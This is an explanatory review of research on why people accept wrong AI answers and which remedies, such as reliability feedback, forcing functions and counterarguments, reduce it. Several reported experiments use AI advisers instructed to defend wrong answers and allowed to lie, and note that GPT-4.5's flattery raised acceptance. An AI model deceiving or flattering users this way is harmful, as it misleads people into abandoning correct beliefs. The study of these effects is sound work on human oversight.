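# Whether classing overacceptance of AI answers as persuasion or as deference to cues changes which remedies work

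## Two explanations of why people accept wrong AI answers, and the remedies each suggests

People often accept wrong answers from AI systems. Many researchers call this overreliance. The narrower term overacceptance covers only the act of accepting a wrong answer, and underacceptance means rejecting a right one. The two broad explanations of overacceptance are that people defer to the system because of what it is or how its output looks, and that the text convinces them. Designers have built remedies on both ideas. Some show users how often the system errs, and others give users reasons to doubt the particular answer.

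*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes a puzzle that shows how alike persuasion and deference to cues can look to an observer. A person sitting in a canoe in a swimming pool takes a rock from the canoe and puts it into the pool. Does the water level go up or down? It goes down. When 90 undergraduates were tested on the paper's 30 questions, only 19% got this one right, the lowest share for any question.

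Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether the water level in a pool goes up or down when a 10 kg rock is moved from a floating canoe to the bottom, and the assistant wrongly answers "up". It explains that the rock itself displaced no water while it lay dry in the canoe, but displaces its own volume on the bottom. Both statements are true and the argument reads well, but it leaves out the water the canoe displaces. A floating canoe displaces water equal in weight to itself and everything it carries, so the rock accounts for 10 litres while it is on board. On the bottom, it displaces only 4 litres, because it is two and a half times as dense as water.

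Suppose an AI assistant wrongly says that the water level rises when a rock is moved from a canoe into the water. One reader accepts the answer because she thinks these systems are good at physics, and she would have accepted it without any reasons. Another follows the argument, pictures the rock dry and then submerged, and concludes that the level must rise. He would have believed the same explanation from a classmate. A notice that the assistant fails half of such puzzles should make her doubt the answer, since she relied only on the assistant's competence, but it may do less for him because the explanation still looks right. Pointing out that the canoe floats higher without the rock should help him. It is less clear whether this would help her, because she was not weighing reasons to begin with.

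### Deference to cues

Cue deference means accepting an answer because of a signal about its source or form, without weighing the reasons given. The research behind this explanation predates chatbots and grew out of work on decision aids in aviation and other fields. Its central term is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The bias produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow bad advice, as in overacceptance.

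Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found automation bias in novices and experts alike, and in teams as well as individuals. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it, so a disclaimer asking users to be careful may well fail too. Their explanation gives attention a central role. Complacency, the related habit of not monitoring a machine, appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. If inattention also causes much overacceptance of AI answers, then correcting people's view of the system may do less than making them stop and check the answer.

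*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) points to two features that distinguish a large language model's (LLM's) advice from an alarm or a recommended dose. The advice comes with fluent explanations that make it more credible, and the model uses the same steady tone on every subject. Okumura's experiment shows that this tone can be a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Four models received correlations too weak to establish a cause. When asked for academic scrutiny, each model withheld a causal judgement in at least 91.7% of trials, but when asked for practical advice on the same data, none did so in more than 18.3%. A user who treats a confident tone as a sign of good evidence would therefore be most misled when asking for practical advice.

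### Persuasion

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "persuasion" for any influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. The term covers both rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and heuristics (decision shortcuts) or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Their definitions for AI outputs depend on whether the text is likely to convince, so applying them doesn't require deciding whether a model intends anything.

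El-Sayed and colleagues' broad category of persuasion is too wide for the contrast drawn here. It includes false authority as a form of deception, yet a user who accepts an answer on false authority is deferring to a cue. Persuasion therefore needs a narrower meaning here, which is accepting an answer because the reasons or appeals in the text changed one's mind. This definition cannot require the reasons to be sound, as the canoe answer shows. El-Sayed and colleagues note that even rational persuasion can mislead people who lack a relevant fact. For example, good arguments could convince someone to feed a child a nutritious meal that contains an allergen. They also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice.

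They propose aiming mitigations at the mechanisms of influence. AI companies had mostly targeted outcomes, for example by barring content that encourages self-harm, but outcomes depend on context. Advice to count calories can help one person and harm another who is already underweight. The mechanisms they list include rapport, human-like traits, personalisation, deception and changes to how a choice is presented. Most of the mitigations they discuss are for developers to carry out, such as tests of persuasive ability and classifiers that detect manipulation, and they left testing these to later work. The remedies considered here involve the user or the interface, but they also assume that it is useful to know how the influence works.

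Deference and persuasion correspond only loosely to the two systems in dual-process theory. Deference would belong to Kahneman's fast, intuitive System 1 and the weighing of arguments to his slower, deliberate System 2, but *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of covert LLM persuaders, suggests that fluently framed arguments may also work through System 1.

### Inoculation before AI

One group of remedies comes directly from persuasion research. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) studied health beliefs that almost nobody disputed, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. He expected these beliefs to be fragile because people had never had to defend them, just as a person raised in a germ-free environment has little resistance to disease. He thought a small dose of the opposing case, together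 with its refutation, should build resistance the way a weakened virus does.

In the experiment, 168 students read short essays and rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. Belief averaged 12.44 with no essays and 9.94 after an essay attacking the belief. Students who had first read arguments supporting the belief ended at 10.54, hardly better. Those who had first read a refutation of the arguments used in the attack ended at 12.16, and a refutation that came after the attack worked about as well, at 12.31. But a prior refutation of different arguments gave no protection, leaving belief at 9.96.

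That last figure matters for AI because a wrong answer will usually come with an argument the user has not seen before. But a later meta-analysis by Banas and Rains (2010), cited in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026), found that protection did extend to arguments the treatment had not covered. The basic effect also seems reliable. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment with 679 participants, and inoculation again worked better than either supporting arguments or no treatment.

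Fransen and colleagues divide an inoculation into a threat, which makes people aware that their belief is open to attack, and a refutation prepared in advance. An explicit forewarning is one way to deliver the threat. Komissarov proposes inoculating students by letting them encounter AI errors under guidance, but says this is untested for AI. Komissarov classes merely telling students about such errors as a supportive defence, the weak kind. Under Fransen and colleagues' definition, telling them looks more like a threat without the refutation.

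### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below follow from the definitions. "Drop" means a drop in overacceptance.

| Remedy | What it acts on | If users defer to cues | If the text persuades them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliability display**: information about how often, or how probably, the AI is right, such as a track record, a confidence mark or a disclaimer | The user's estimate of the source | Large drop when the display shows poor reliability | Little change, because the reasons look as good as before |
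| **Cognitive forcing function**: a step that makes users think before they can accept, such as a delay or a required first guess | The user's attention to the question | Large drop, because the cue no longer settles the matter alone | Small drop; more time with a convincing argument may even strengthen it |
| **Critique prompt**: a request to look for weak assumptions or errors in the AI's reasoning | The user's reading of the argument | Modest drop, mainly from getting the user to read the reasons | Large drop, if the user can find the flaw |
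| **Inoculation**: advance preparation against a misleading message | The standing of the source, or the user's knowledge of the technique | Drop when it discredits the source | Drop when it exposes the technique |
| **Forewarning**: notice before a conversation that the AI may try to influence the user or select its information | The user's view of what the AI is doing | Drop, because the source looks less trustworthy | Drop only if the user starts to argue back |
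| **Counterargument**: a case against the AI's answer, beside it or after it | The reasons themselves | Little change, or a switch to whichever side carries the stronger cue | Large drop |

If the classification matters, a remedy should work better on the kind of acceptance it was designed for. An experimenter could test this by giving some people a bare answer and others the same answer with reasons, then adding a remedy for half of each group. A reliability display should reduce acceptance of bare answers more, and a counterargument should reduce acceptance of answers with reasons more. If each remedy worked equally well on both, that would suggest that the label makes little difference to the choice of remedy. Jones and colleagues found that conversation moves people more than a bare hint does, which complicates the comparison because bare answers leave less acceptance for any remedy to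 remove.

Reliability displays and counterarguments are the best remedies for testing the two explanations against each other. Forewarning is less useful because it can both lower trust in the source and put people on guard against the argument. Critique prompts are also a poor test, because designers often build them as forcing functions.

### Less acceptance and better discernment

A remedy can cut overacceptance by making people accept fewer answers overall, including right ones. Users need discernment, the ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A simple measure of it is the share of right answers they accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept.

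Suppose an assistant answers 70 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and users who reject its answer choose the other option. If users accept 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, they get 63 + 6 = 69 questions correct. A stern warning that lowers both rates by 20 points cuts overacceptance from 80% to 60%, but users then get only 49 + 12 = 61 correct. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, stays at 10 points. If the warning had lowered only the acceptance of wrong answers, users would have gotten 75 correct.

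If the assistant is right with probability *p* and a remedy lowers the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by *d* each, final accuracy changes by *d*(1 − 2*p*). Accuracy therefore falls whenever the assistant is right more than half the time. When it is right half the time, a common setting in experiments, the change is zero, so a study with equal numbers of right and wrong answers can hide a loss of accuracy that users of a better assistant would experience.

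In inoculation studies like McGuire's, researchers count any resistance to persuasion as success, so they cannot tell when inoculation has made people reject a correct argument. One of the four truisms McGuire used was that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year. Doctors no longer advise that, so a student successfully inoculated against arguments challenging this truism would have resisted a correct one.

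Adding explanations can also make people accept AI answers more often without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged from a table of facts whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but they were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra acceptance was of wrong predictions.

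### Rival possibilities

Persuasion and deference to cues may operate together. Jones and colleagues suggest that one of their results may be the sum of two separate effects, one from the adviser's track record and one from its skill at persuasion. If so, most overacceptance would involve both, and a remedy aimed at one would leave the other in place. Combining a reliability display with a counterargument should then work better than either alone.

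A fluent argument may also act as a cue. A reader may notice that an explanation exists, find it tidy, and accept the answer without following the reasoning. Results from Marusich and colleagues give some support to this, since the presence of an explanation seemed to matter more than its persuasive force, and reliance tapered off in the extreme condition. The results are not conclusive, because the exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme texts may have put readers off, and a neutral explanation may persuade because it is plain. But if arguments do act as cues, we cannot assume that someone who accepts an answer with an argument was persuaded by it, and a reliability display could work as well for a long argument as for a one-word hint.

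Users may also be unable to check the answer by either route. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on LLMs that audit code, summarises earlier human studies as showing that explanations can raise overreliance, but lower it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation also lowers overreliance. Checking the canoe answer takes some knowledge of how things float, and a reader without it gains little from a pause or an invitation to find the flaw. Jones and colleagues found that people with little confidence in their own answer moved about as readily towards false claims as towards true ones. For such people, remedies that only demand more effort should lower acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. To tell right answers from wrong ones better, they would need new information, such as a counterargument that mentions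 the canoe or a confidence mark that differs from one answer to the next. The counterargument treats overacceptance as persuasion, while the confidence mark treats it as deference to cues.

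## An adviser that is always wrong, with and without its arguments

The third of four experiments by Jones and colleagues compared an adviser's bare answers with answers backed by arguments. About half the people in each group also received outcome feedback, which told them the correct answer after each question. Like a reliability display, this remedy shows people how often the adviser has been wrong but gives them no argument against its next answer. If the arguments are what persuade people, feedback should therefore help less when the adviser gives arguments.

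### Five questions with the same adviser

Participants in all four experiments first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (the answer is forward). Participants then went through five of these questions with an adviser and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to lie.

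Over the first four questions, the adviser established a track record of being right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

In Experiment 1, 123 undergraduates received feedback. On the last question, 95% switched if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In Experiment 2, another 128 received no feedback, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Without feedback, students were about as likely to switch after four wrong answers from the adviser as after four right ones.

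People noticed some of the errors. In Experiment 2, they rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often than the always-right one, yet they followed both equally. In Experiment 1, people who had seen the always-wrong adviser fail four times gave it 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, and most of them still took its advice. A remedy can therefore lower people's opinion of a source without reducing their acceptance of its advice as much. The researchers had also told everyone that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. These instructions resemble a disclaimer or a warning before a conversation, but everyone received them, so their effect is unknown.

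These two experiments made acceptance easy because participants had very little confidence about the last question. The researchers estimated that about 40% of people would have switched by chance. Taking advice on a question you can't answer is also sensible, unless you know the adviser is always wrong. In that case, with only two options, you can use the advice by picking the other one.

### A one-line hint against a conversation

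Experiment 3 was a harder test of the adviser's influence. The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always defended the wrong answer to it. The researchers randomly divided 420 undergraduates into eight groups. Half the groups had a conversation with the adviser, while the other half saw a single line from "the LLM Assistant" that said which answer was correct but gave no reasons. Half the groups received feedback. The adviser had been either right on all four earlier questions or wrong on all four.

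Overall, 42% of people switched to the wrong answer after a conversation and 17% after a hint. Chance alone would have produced about 3%.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Feedback | Switched after a conversation | Switched after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | No | 48% | 16% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Always right | No | 38% | 19% |
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 25% |

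Acceptance of the hint roughly measures the cue part, because the hint gives people nothing to weigh except that an AI gave the answer. The extra acceptance that the conversation adds roughly measures the argument part. For the always-wrong adviser without feedback, the cue part was 16 percentage points and the argument part was the other 32, or two-thirds of the total.

Feedback on the always-wrong adviser reduced acceptance by about 56% in conversation and about 63% for hints, so a remedy aimed at the source worked nearly as well, in proportion, against arguments as against a bare answer. With feedback, 21% of people switched after a conversation, compared with the 38% who would have switched if feedback had removed only the 10 points that it took off the hint. The extra switching after a conversation, compared with a hint, therefore also fell by about half, from 32 points to 15. An argument's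 force thus depends partly on who is making it, perhaps because people who distrust an adviser read its arguments more critically or stop paying attention to them.

However, people still accepted more of the adviser's answers in conversation. Even after four confirmed errors, about one person in five gave up a correct answer they had felt almost sure of.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether the adviser's record mattered more in conversation than for hints. Among people who received feedback, they found no significant interaction (p = .566). They therefore suggest that the record and the conversation have separate effects that add together. Their model adds effects in log-odds, which means multiplying the odds. For the always-wrong adviser, feedback cut the odds of accepting a hint to about a third of what they were without feedback. The same reduction in conversation would lower acceptance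 from 48% to 24%, close to the 21% they observed.

This is weak evidence that the two effects are equal, since each group had only 39 to 61 people. The fall from 16% to 6% for hints is a drop from roughly nine people to three. On the secondary measure, change in confidence, the record did have a larger effect in conversation, though the difference was barely significant (p = .049). The earlier questions suggest that arguments may slow people in learning not to trust the adviser. As feedback built up, acceptance of wrong hints fell from 29% on the first question to 4% on the fourth. In conversation, acceptance fell from 61% to 42%, and that trend was not significant.

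The conversation also differed from the hint in ways other than giving reasons. People in the hint groups read that they would get "a hint from an experimental AI assistant", and the word "experimental" may have put some of them off. GPT-4.5 could also flatter people. Across the experiments, people were more likely to switch when the model's first message complimented them, even after the researchers controlled for how the person had opened the conversation. Flattery may therefore explain some of the effect attributed to arguments. On the other hand, GPT-4.5 gave up its assigned position in 8% of the conversations in Experiment 3, and an adviser that never gave in would probably have won over more people.

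The result is also limited because the participants were all students at one American university, earned nothing extra for correct answers, and took the whole test in one session. GPT-4.5 is no longer available, and newer models may argue better.

### The same feedback can increase overacceptance

When the adviser had a good record, feedback made people more likely to accept its final wrong answer. After a conversation, 67% of people switched with feedback, compared with 38% without it, while after a hint 25% switched with feedback, compared with 19% without it.

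If we give the good and bad records equal weight, 44% of people in conversation accepted the wrong answer with feedback and 43% without it. Feedback made people accept the bad adviser's answer less often and the good adviser's more often, so the total barely changed. This shift is normally desirable, because an adviser that has been right so far is usually more likely to be right again. But although a track record helps users decide which adviser to trust, they can't use it to identify which of a good adviser's answers is wrong.

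When an assistant is right nine times in ten, most of the feedback on it will be good, so feedback may also raise acceptance of the wrong answer. Acceptance may not have much room to rise, since people start out trusting. In Experiment 4, which used GPT-5, 83% of people who disagreed with the model on the first question switched to its answer. After four correct answers, 90% did, which was not a significant increase. In a comparison that better matched how often the model was right, the rise from 74% to 90% was significant (p = .041).

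A bad record may also make people reject right answers. In Experiment 1 the adviser's last answer was right for about half the participants, which let the researchers compare responses to right and wrong answers. The advantage of right answers over wrong ones, measured by how far people's confidence moved, was 28 points smaller after a bad record than after a good one (p = .042). The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people with an always-wrong adviser would examine its claims more closely. The comparison used only 76 people, and Jones and colleagues advise caution, but it gives no sign that learning about a bad adviser improves discernment.

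Feedback is also hard to get outside an experiment. People often ask an AI about things they do not know, the results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and some questions are never settled. A static reliability display is one substitute, but it covers errors in general and does not show users which mistakes they accepted.

### What people lose without the argument

The hint produced less overacceptance than the conversation, but this doesn't by itself show that an AI should give answers without reasons. People in Experiment 3 also used the conversation to judge the answer. On the first four questions, among people who disagreed with the adviser and got no feedback, 81% accepted a right answer after a conversation and 48% accepted a wrong one. After a hint, 25% accepted a right answer and 32% accepted a wrong one. Discernment, the difference between the two rates, was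 33 points with a conversation and slightly below zero with a hint.

The 33-point difference may be an overestimate. It was small on the first question, at 65% versus 59%, and grew later. From a model of the pooled results of all four experiments, the researchers estimate that the advantage of right answers is about 1 point for someone who starts 50% confident and 17 points for someone who starts 90% confident. But confidence is a poor safeguard, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

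Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using American adults recruited online. Everyone who received advice got feedback. On the last question, 90% of people accepted the model's answer if it had always been right, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the rates were 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant. If people simply followed whoever had the better record, a good record should have helped the human advisers as much as it helped the model.

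Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers may have lost the credit because of their explanations. When defending a right answer, the humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the models. One human adviser claimed that the helium in the balloon "makes it defy gravity". People may also expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. In Experiment 3, a good record helped even the bare hint, so giving no explanation may sometimes work better than giving a bad one.

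The human advisers' explanations were poor, but this helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People accepted 65% of the human advisers' right answers and 33% of their wrong ones, a difference of 32 points. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference of 15 points. Wrong answers are easier to reject when the arguments for them are weak, and people lose this help as models get better at arguing.

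### A false verdict, with and without an explanation

A conversation mixes arguments with rapport and back-and-forth, so it cannot show the effect of written reasons alone. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*, tested that effect more directly with 1,192 people. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI verdict on each, and could then change the rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also read a short explanation by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model.

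A false verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the total effect on each kind of headline. In Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues, after a bad record without feedback, the hint alone produced only a third as much acceptance as a conversation did.

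The two results are hard to compare because one counts people who switched sides and the other measures movement along a scale. We should also expect the proportions to differ. A person who is 95% sure of an answer needs more than a bare contradiction to give it up, whereas few readers can be sure whether an unfamiliar headline is true. And a sentence or two from GPT-3 is probably a weaker argument than even a short conversation with GPT-4.5, which could reply to objections. The effects of cues and arguments therefore have no fixed sizes, and a designer would have to measure them for each task.

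For trivia statements, false verdicts without explanations shifted beliefs strongly, lowering belief in true statements by 2.57 points and raising belief in false ones by 1.19. Adding explanations had no significant further effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so do not need reasons to change their minds. On questions of this kind, a remedy that targets the explanation would prevent almost none of the change in belief.

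The results for news headlines also show that some readers paid attention to what the explanations said. The researchers classed an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the verdict. For example, GPT-3 supported a false headline that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour the organisation had supposedly planned. The researchers classed this as invalid because a bus tour would not show that the organisation had announced the event. When a false explanation was invalid, belief in the false headline was 0.35 points lower than when it was valid (p = .02). Adding an explanation raised belief by about the same amount on average. If explanations worked only as a sign that the answer had been checked carefully, their logic should not have mattered.

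Validity had no significant effect on true headlines or false trivia, so this protection was inconsistent. It would also not protect against an explanation that is valid but rests on an invented fact. One explanation in the study supported a made-up story about Elon Musk with the claim that he had offered to buy Facebook.

The results on participants' trust in AI fit the division into two parts quite well. After a bare false verdict, one standard deviation more trust went with an extra 0.38-point rise in belief in false headlines and an extra 0.64-point fall in belief in true ones. But trust did not significantly change how much an explanation added. This suggests that lowering trust would weaken the effect of the verdict but not that of the explanation, whereas in Experiment 3 feedback seemed to weaken both. Experiment 3 is better evidence on this point because it randomly varied the information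 people received about the adviser. Danry and colleagues measured trust only after the task, when people may have reported more trust because they had followed the AI.

### Feedback combined with money

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call overacceptance "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their participants answered seven problems from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

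Participants could choose to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. On each problem, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. In the first study, people without the chatbot got 46% of the problems right. People with access to it got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

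In the third study, Shaw and Nave offered some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for every correct answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, acceptance of its wrong answers fell from 80% to 58%, and acceptance of its right answers rose from 88% to 92%. Discernment therefore rose from about 8 points to about 35. The incentives and feedback reduced overacceptance without increasing underacceptance, as a designer would hope.

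The cause of the improvement is less clear. The chatbot was right or wrong at random, so people could not have learned from its record simply to trust or distrust it. Participants did get better at the problems themselves. On a problem they had to solve without the chatbot, accuracy was 64% with money and feedback and 42% without them. All seven problems contained the same kind of trap, so someone who has fallen into it once may check the next answer more carefully. If so, the feedback worked by training people on the task, and it might help less on a mix of unrelated questions.

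Money may also have contributed to the effect, since Shaw and Nave tested it only together with feedback. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied money by itself. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and the AI's answers were almost always wrong. Participants could also decline to answer. In one experiment with 843 people, some gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The money led people with access to the AI to ask for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and raised their share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. People without the AI got about 28% right with or without money. Caring more about the answer evidently helps, but most of the harm remained. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiment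 could not show whether money would also make people reject good advice.

Shaw and Nave's chatbot always gave a reason for its answer, and no group received bare answers, so the errors that persisted in these studies do not show that people surrendered without thinking. Some participants may have read a rationale for the tempting answer, found that it matched their own first thought, and been persuaded. That would count as persuasion under the definitions used here, and the remedy would have to address the rationale.

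### Do careful thinkers resist wrong answers better?

Danry and colleagues used three Cognitive Reflection Test questions to measure whether people habitually check their first thoughts. People who scored well were not significantly better protected against false verdicts, with or without explanations, as they should have been if overacceptance came mainly from a failure to think. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline did no better, and explanations misled them somewhat more when the headline was false.

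Results on other measures are more hopeful. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to win over, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation, but self-rated expertise made no difference. In the first study by Shaw and Nave, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were much less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, but the second study did not find this. In both studies, people who trusted AI more followed it more.

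The kind of question may explain some of the disagreement. People can work out the price of the ball or find the flaw in a bad argument about a balloon by thinking harder, but they can't find out that way whether a politician visited Poland last week. A careful reader may notice that the explanation for such a claim doesn't support its verdict, but needs another source to check whether the verdict is true.

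## Making users pause, or question the AI's reasoning, before they accept

Thinking harder can expose some wrong answers, but people often turn to an AI to avoid that effort. Cognitive forcing functions make them do some of that thinking anyway. Designers borrowed the idea from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors who might otherwise settle on the first diagnosis that fits. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that users form a general view of how competent the system is and seldom weigh each explanation, so an explanation may raise acceptance just by being there. This is deference to a cue, and an interruption at the moment of decision should weaken it.

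### Three forcing functions

In the experiment, 199 American adults looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour from about ten more. A simulated AI advised them and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrate, such as the rice in a dish of chicken and rice, and suggested replacing an ingredient that had little carbohydrate.

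Two of the designs showed the advice at once, with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised and figures for the carbohydrate and flavour of each suggested replacement. One of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three designs were forcing functions. One made people click a button to see the advice, another made them answer alone before seeing it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image.

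None of these steps asked users to look for a mistake, though later papers are sometimes imprecise about this. For example, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that the 2021 study required users to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, which would have been a critique prompt. The study's forcing functions gave people time or a reason to pay attention, and let them decide how to use that time or attention.

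| | Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient over all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing function | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing functions reduced overacceptance by a quarter and undid a little under half of the harm from the AI's wrong advice, but people still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. For the whole decision, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people got the whole decision right only 9% of the time with a forcing function and 3% without one. People can spot rice that the AI missed by looking at the picture again, but the best replacement depended on a database of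 flavour molecules, and people can't work out how many molecules two ingredients share by thinking for half a minute.

Accuracy over all meals did not improve significantly, so people may also have rejected more right answers. Given that the AI was right on three meals in four, a rough calculation from rounded averages suggests that people accepted its right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the advice at once and about 67% of the time with a forcing function. Forcing functions therefore seem to have reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, raising discernment from about 8 points to about 19. For the whole decision, the same calculation gives no gain in discernment, which was about 16 points without a forcing function and 15 with one.

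The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so requiring a first guess was not clearly better than imposing a 30-second wait. Adding the confidence figure, a simple reliability display, to the explanation also made no significant difference. But with only a few dozen people per design, the experiment could have detected only large differences.

### Who gains from the extra effort

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people like the most protective designs least. The evidence is mainly correlational. People who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. Average ratings differed little between designs. On five-point scales, trust was 3.91 with immediate advice and 3.72 with a forcing function, and willingness to use the system often was 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was significant, although people found the forcing functions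 significantly more complex.

The researchers also divided people by need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the higher half, forcing functions cut acceptance of the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. A significant drop in one half and a non-significant drop in the other do not show that the two drops differ, so this is weaker evidence of unequal benefit than it may seem. Both halves found the right ingredient more often, with the rate rising from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower. Performance on the whole decision improved significantly only in the higher half.

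When the AI gave its advice immediately, people who enjoy thinking accepted its wrong ingredient more often than people who enjoy it less. The second group made more mistakes of their own (38% against 16%), so they often disagreed with the AI without being right. A low rate of overacceptance can therefore reflect confusion as well as vigilance.

People high in need for cognition also rated forcing functions lower than immediate advice on trust and preference, while others rated the two about the same. If designers let users switch the step off, the people it helps most might be the ones who do so. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* identifies need for cognition as an important difference between users, partly because of these results. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a similar pattern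 in research on 1,000 students who used ChatGPT, where a general willingness to think mattered more than a desire to check claims on a particular subject.

### Forcing functions for generated text

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested forcing functions on 34 people who were writing with a language model, a very different task from picking an ingredient from a list. In each of eight tasks, participants helped to create example conversations for training a company's support assistant. They asked questions as an employee might, then corrected the replies that the model drafted from a reference document. Some drafts contained hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the document. The forcing functions, Read First, Highlighting and Formulate, were each named after the step they added.

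Hallucinations made the finished text significantly worse. The forcing functions improved the text overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. A study of 34 people could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so this is not strong evidence that forcing functions fail to reduce that damage.

The study also found that people often kept their own correct answer and added the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted. A multiple-choice experiment can't reveal this. For example, if the document says that the company pays for home internet but not for office chairs, a participant might write this correctly and then paste in the model's incorrect sentence about a chair allowance.

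Requiring users to guess before they see the AI's answer preserves their guess, but in free writing that isn't enough, because they can still add a sentence from the model that contradicts their own. It is hard to see users who do this as persuaded, since they should have noticed the contradiction if they had weighed the two sentences against each other. Deference explains the behavior better, or perhaps they just want to leave nothing out.

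Forcing functions have also failed where people choose between fixed options. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three of them with 373 participants, who received biased AI recommendations for decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), none of the three reduced the bias from the recommendations, and they failed most markedly among people low in need for cognition.

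*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, an earlier experiment on similar emergencies, found a remedy that did work. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system gave a descriptive flag instead, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without AI. This fits deference to the form of the advice, since a recommendation can settle the decision in a way that a flag does not. But the result would have been the same if people had ignored the flags, and they might ignore a good system's flags too.

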